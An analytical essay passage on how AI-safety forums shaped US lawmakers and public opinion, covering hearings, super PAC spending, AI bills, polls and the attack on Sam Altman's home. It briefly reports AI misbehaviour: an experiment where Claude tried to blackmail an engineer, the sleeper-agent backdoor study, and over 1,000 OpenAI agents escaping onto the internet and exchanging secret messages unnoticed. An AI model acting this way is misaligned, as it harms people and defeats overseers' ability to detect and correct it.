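The hearing with the *Matrix* clip took place less than three months after *AI 2027* appeared, and much of it covered the same subjects. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that does its own research. Jill Tokuda asked whether a country might lose control of its AI altogether, and Krishnamoorthi announced an AGI Safety Act.

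The only evidence here that the scenario influenced the members is their similar language, since they gave other sources. Tokuda credited the testimony of Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, who had told the committee that America was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one towards superintelligence (Beall, 2025).

According to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Neal Dunn asked Anthropic's witness about an experiment in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and about another on "sleeper agents". In the sleeper-agent study, led by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researchers trained models to behave well until a particular signal appeared, then found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. In 2019 Hubinger and several colleagues had posted a theoretical argument on the Alignment Forum that an AI might deceive its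 trainers in this way. Dunn may never have heard of the forum, but he was asking about an argument posted there that its proponents had since turned into an experiment.

Criticism of the network also reached Congress. Another member, Ashley Hinson, asked how Anthropic handled possible conflicts of interest, given that key people on its team had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy.

### The accelerationists' route

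Marc Andreessen, who had endorsed e/acc's case for speed, could reach lawmakers more directly. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections). Its backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network planned to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back.

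The network claims to have raised more than $140 million, but the donations it has reported are smaller. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives a total of $50.8 million by the start of 2026, including $12.5 million each from Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) adds $25 million from the first quarter, all of it from the two men and their firm. That makes

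50.8 + 25 = $75.8 million,

which agrees with Transformer's figure of over $75 million. The rest of the $140 million may consist of promises, or of money that affiliated groups didn't have to report in the same filings.

Accelerationists also had allies in the White House. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, became a senior AI adviser there in 2025. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, wrote that August that "doomer" narratives had been wrong, and in October he accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. Vance had similarly suggested in Paris that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Andreessen had made this argument in 2023, but many economists had also made it about other industries.

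There is therefore strong evidence that money and people moved along this route, but weaker evidence that ideas did. Investors in AI companies have a clear interest in light regulation, so they would probably have funded these campaigns even if nobody had written about the will of the universe.

Anthropic put $20 million into a rival group, Public First Action, which supports safety rules. The two sides' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. He lost in June. He told The Intercept that the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

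The industry did badly in the November elections. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures don't separate AI from cryptocurrency. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) found that most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed were beaten, and Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many of those Republicans might have lost regardless of their views on AI.

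### Sanders meets Yudkowsky

In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their institute's offices in Berkeley. On 3 September he and Congressman Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, and said he was siding with "doomers".

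The proposal resembles what Yudkowsky had asked for in TIME, but Sanders would enforce it abroad through international agreements and export controls, without bombing. Their documented meeting seven months earlier is stronger evidence of influence than the resemblance alone, but Sanders had other sources. He had discussed the dangers of AI on stage with Geoffrey Hinton in November 2025, before he went to Berkeley. The Stanford Daily's *Sanders, Khanna denounce role of AI in wealth inequality* (2026) reports that he spoke at Stanford in the same month as the Berkeley meeting, condemning the use of AI to enrich billionaires and calling for protections for workers.

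In April, Sanders held a discussion with American and Chinese scientists. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that he cited the 2023 extinction statement and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. He also relied on Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Andreessen and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, criticised him for including scientists from China.

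Sen. Bernie Sanders mostly cited recent events as reasons for the bill. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from his office, he and Casar pointed to more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that had got onto the internet without permission and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They also quoted the companies' own promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous. The announcement doesn't mention Yudkowsky or his institute.

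### The dispute over Anthropic's bill

By October 2026, people with ties to the same network were arguing with one another over the wording of a bill. Anthropic had been circulating the draft in Congress, and Politico published it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first, and no other agency could act. The bill would also override some state laws.

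Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft required outside evaluators to register but not to hold a licence, and it allowed AI companies to pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

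Both sides have strong links through personnel and money. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The foundation, now renamed, is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Hashim's criticism. Their common background therefore didn't lead the two sides to the same policy. They did agree that a law should deal with AI that escapes human control, a danger Good and Vinge had only imagined.

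### Did progress and famous scientists matter more?

The simplest rival explanation is that lawmakers responded to AI itself rather than to forum arguments. Blumenthal questioned Altman nearly nine years after *Superintelligence* came out, but less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Platformer attributes the Trump administration's second thoughts about safety in 2026 to a powerful new model. Witnesses also took forecasts from outside the forums. One told a House committee in 2025 that Ray Kurzweil "was dead on" in predicting human-level AI by 2029 (Defense One, 2025).

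Visible progress in AI explains the timing of Congress's interest much better than the forums do, but it explains less well which danger lawmakers talk about. A chatbot that writes essays most obviously threatens jobs and schools, and Blumenthal thought of jobs first. But people who feared a loss of control over AI had arguments, draft laws and trained staff ready when Congress became interested.

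Eminent scientists are a partly separate influence on lawmakers. Hinton came from mainstream research, and a senator can trust a Nobel laureate's warnings without being influenced by LessWrong. But the statement he and hundreds of others signed came from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy some months earlier.

These influences are hard to separate in the testimony that CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, gave to a House subcommittee. To show that AGI might arrive soon, the testimony quoted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rather than any forum. But according to Politico, CSET got almost all of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

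## Did the forums change what the public expects?

Most Americans share the view of the forums' safety researchers that AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in late September 2026. In it, 64% said AI development in the United States was too fast, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, including majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%). The result doesn't depend much on which answers people can choose. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 63% said the same in February, although people could also say they weren't sure, as 16% did. Most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey also seemed to want a pause or a slowdown.

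People can want AI to slow down for very different reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job. In Fortune's version of the story, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), he pictures self-driving trucks driving the interstate day and night.

The public also expects much less of AI than the people who build it. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked American adults and Anthropic staff about the next few years (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff,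 and reports that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. The researchers also put each person's answers into an economic model, which gave median American growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Both rates are far above normal, but respondents might not themselves expect the growth that the model calculated from their answers.

Anthropic's staff, like the forums' regulars, expect drastic change soon, and most of the public does not. This gap is some evidence that short AI timelines haven't spread far beyond the people who follow the subject closely, though the gap might have been wider without the forums. However, Anthropic's staff are not a sample of forum members, and they have a financial stake in AI's success.

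### Jobs before extinction

For the largest survey of what people fear, Anthropic (2026), YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. From a list of 20 possible harms, 64% were worried about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. They worried more about criminals, governments and terrorists using AI than about AI "going rogue". Travis M. compared 16 worries in *What's scaring people about AI* and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest.

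These are mostly what Harket and colleagues called tangible risks, whereas most of the LessWrong posts they studied were abstract even after ChatGPT's release.

Reddit is closer to the public in this respect. One analyst collected 6,374 posts about AI from early 2026 and grouped them into 23 topics, including job losses, regulation, AI-generated spam and whether machines could be persons. No topic had more than about a tenth of the posts. The most negative posts were about things already happening to people, such as losing work or finding schools full of AI-written homework, rather than extinction. But the analyst found the posts with 40 search terms, among them "AI safety" and "AI replace jobs", so the range of topics partly reflects those terms. The analyst also used a program to rate tone, and it could have missed the pessimism in calmly worded predictions of extinction.

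Transformer goes further and says that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI, in every demographic group, in 2025 polling by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to press for safer AI. Seismic's researchers describe a narrower finding. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four random messages.

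Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of six. The method makes people choose, which stops them from calling everything important, but it measures only how the messages compare with one another, so all 18 might have moved people, or none might have. A message can also fail because people find it hopeless or badly phrased, even if they believe it. People may also misjudge what would make them act, since the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter.

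Seismic Foundation's earlier survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), covered more than 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as one of several surveys in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. So when people can express as many worries as they like, about as many worry about losing control as about jobs.

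### From 80% to 9%

Wording matters even more when the question is about extinction. In summer 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults, without giving examples, to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". Only 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons, 37% for pandemics and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

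The table sets this result beside answers to other questions.

| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | US adults, 2026 | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war? | US voters, 2023 | 70% agreed |
| Does AI "going rogue" worry you? | Americans aged 16 and over, 2025 | Between 25% and 50% worried |
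| Which of these are most likely to cause extinction? (up to three from a list) | British adults, 2023 | 17% picked AI |
| What three things are most likely to cause extinction? (no list) | British adults, 2024 | 9% named AI |

The third result is a range because Anthropic doesn't give the exact figure. It says only that at least a quarter of people worried about each harm on the list, and that fewer than half worried about each harm outside the top three.

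Someone could easily count towards the 80% and not the 9%, for example if they want people to stay in charge of AI because they don't want software to decide whether they get a mortgage. The drop from 17% to 9% is also larger than it looks, because people who saw YouGov's list in 2023 seem to have picked about two dangers each, while nearly everyone without a list named three. AI therefore made up about 8.5% of all answers with the list (17 / 2) and about 3% without it (9 / 3). Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may be afraid of looking silly.

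In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, Americans gave a median 15% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, three times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a slightly broader question. But the most common answer among Americans was about 1%, and many had presumably never thought about the probability before the survey, so the higher median is weak evidence that the public is more afraid than the experts.

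Polls on a pause need to be read with similar care. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, reports that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate one in advanced AI until developers prove it safe. In Anthropic's survey, only 27% put slowing AI down for safety among their top three ways to make it benefit humanity. Each sponsor has an interest in its result, but the questions alone could explain most of the difference, because people can support a pause without giving up other priorities but have to leave something out when they choose a top three.

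### Films, news and chatbots

The public and the forums can agree without either having persuaded the other. Both can see the same technology improving, and the public also has other sources of information about AI.

Films about dangerous machines are older than the forums. Theusch mentioned "Terminator", which came out in 1984, seven years before the Extropians had a mailing list. People would probably have some idea of machines turning on their makers even if LessWrong had never existed. Trippenbach and colleagues think such films help audiences imagine a loss of control but also make the danger seem to belong with superhero villains.

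The public's expectations also come from the news, where stories about particular victims seem to attract far more attention than general warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout the period they studied, despite the extinction statement and the first international safety summit in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides by people who had confided in chatbots. Searches are an imperfect measure, since people can believe a warning they hear on television without looking it up.

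People also form opinions by using AI. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. Perhaps experience reassures people by showing them what AI can't do, but hopeful people are also more likely to take up a new tool. Anthropic notes that the heaviest users tend to adopt any technology early.

These sources aren't entirely separate from the forums. When an executive warns of extinction on the evening news, viewers may be hearing Bostrom's argument third-hand. Few people would know where they got the idea, so asking them wouldn't help much. Researchers could instead follow the same people for several years, record what they read and watch, and check whether those who come across a forum argument change their answers more than similar people who don't.

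### The Harvard talk

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience. They argue, as Yudkowsky had in TIME, that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone and that governments should stop anyone from building one. National opinion moved very little in the months around the book's publication. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier, a difference within the margin of error. But people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to a question about daily life.

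The closest thing to a direct test comes from a talk Soares gave about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections collected from colleagues, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

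About 180 people attended and could answer an anonymous survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people whose two surveys the researchers could match. The organisers adapted the main question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment, from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. People answered it by choosing one of seven ranges.

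The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which sounds like a jump of 20 points. The mean rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Another 29 went up and six went down. Averaged over only the 35 who changed, the rise was

6.4 × 89 / 35 ≈ 16 percentage points.

People who knew less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

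| Familiarity before the talk | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One would expect this pattern if the arguments persuade people the first time they hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that experts may have found it easier to weigh Kestin's objections, but only two experts changed their answers. The researchers also asked about familiarity only after the talk, so people whom Soares had surprised may have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand. That would produce some of the pattern by itself.

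Before the talk, there was no clear difference between the estimates of people who already knew the arguments and those of people who didn't. This is surprising if exposure to the arguments makes people more worried. The most likely explanation is that newcomers who found the idea absurd were put off by the book's title and didn't attend.

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have raised their estimates after thinking about extinction for an hour without hearing Soares. Some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the matched group would exaggerate the effect. Soares was also one of the study's two authors. A stronger test would invite more people than the hall could hold, admit half by lottery, and ask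 both halves the same questions that week and three months later.

Suppose the whole effect was real and lasting, and that everyone would respond as this audience did. The net share who moved up was (29 − 6) / 89, or about 26%. To raise the estimates of a net 1% of America's roughly 265 million adults, Soares would need an audience of about

2.65 million / 0.26 ≈ 10 million people.

A book or a television interview could reach that many, but probably with less effect than an hour in the same room.

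### From closed doors to crowds

Yudkowsky and Soares did not always want a mass audience. According to Transformer, much of the AI safety world for years preferred private meetings, long technical posts and direct access to officials, partly out of fear that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The pair's institute has since turned to public outreach. In March 2026, Soares and Holly Elmore, the founder of the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came.

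Some campaigners want to attract more people by working with those who have other complaints about AI. John Sherman, the television producer who joined the cause because of Yudkowsky's TIME article, still cares most about extinction but thinks safety advocates should seek out parents worried about their children and neighbours worried about data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will pass AI laws either way and that the organised groups that take part will shape them. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from their message test that campaigns about jobs and children are likely to create demand for regulation that would also reduce the larger risks.

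Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this would be a mistake. A movement that takes up everyone's cause may drop existential risk when bargaining over a bill, because few of its members joined over that issue. The demands that attract supporters, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy either. He thinks the safety community's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could destroy both. He admits that the present approach has drawbacks, since a small group who feel like insiders know far more than everyone else, and says he has no solution to that.

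The message test gives Leicht's first worry some support. When people must choose among AI's dangers, they tend not to choose extinction, and legislators often have to choose. But Senator Sanders, who has long campaigned against the power of billionaires, has proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence outright, so a populist doesn't have to drop the issue. The bill is only a proposal, though, and Leicht's prediction is about which provisions remain after negotiation. One test would be to follow bills with broad coalitions and check whether their provisions on loss of control last from the first draft to the final vote.

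Sherman's career shows the risk to credibility. The Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that if the public understood the danger, it would reasonably want the work shut down.

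### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer published this account soon after the arrest, and its claims about the man are allegations.

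Earlier in the year the suspect had written Substack posts about existential risk from AI. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server over the previous couple of years. His username came from the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

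The messages are evidence that he spent some time among people who fear AI, averaging fewer than one and a half messages a month. They can't show how that contact affected him. Other members may have made him more extreme or even held him back for a while, or he may have joined because he already held extreme views. Even a complete record of what he read wouldn't settle this, because nobody can observe what he would have done without reading it.

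The fact that thousands of others read the same warnings and attacked nobody doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose that one in ten million people would attempt such an attack without reading about extinction, and that reading about it doubles the risk. Two in ten million readers would then attempt one. That would be a serious effect, but nobody could detect it from a single attack or from the peaceful behaviour of everyone else.

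Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement that could turn people's anger into political action. It also points out that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. This comparison is evidence against a strong and regular effect, but it doesn't rule out a rare one or show that a larger movement would have stopped this attacker.

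Within 48 hours of the firebombing, police arrested two more people on suspicion of shooting at the same house, then released them during the investigation. Neither was reportedly connected to the first suspect. People in AI safety quickly condemned the firebombing, while users of Reddit and Instagram joked about it and asked where they could contribute to bail. A few jokes don't measure public opinion, but the people who made them could resent a rich man who runs an AI company without any influence from LessWrong.
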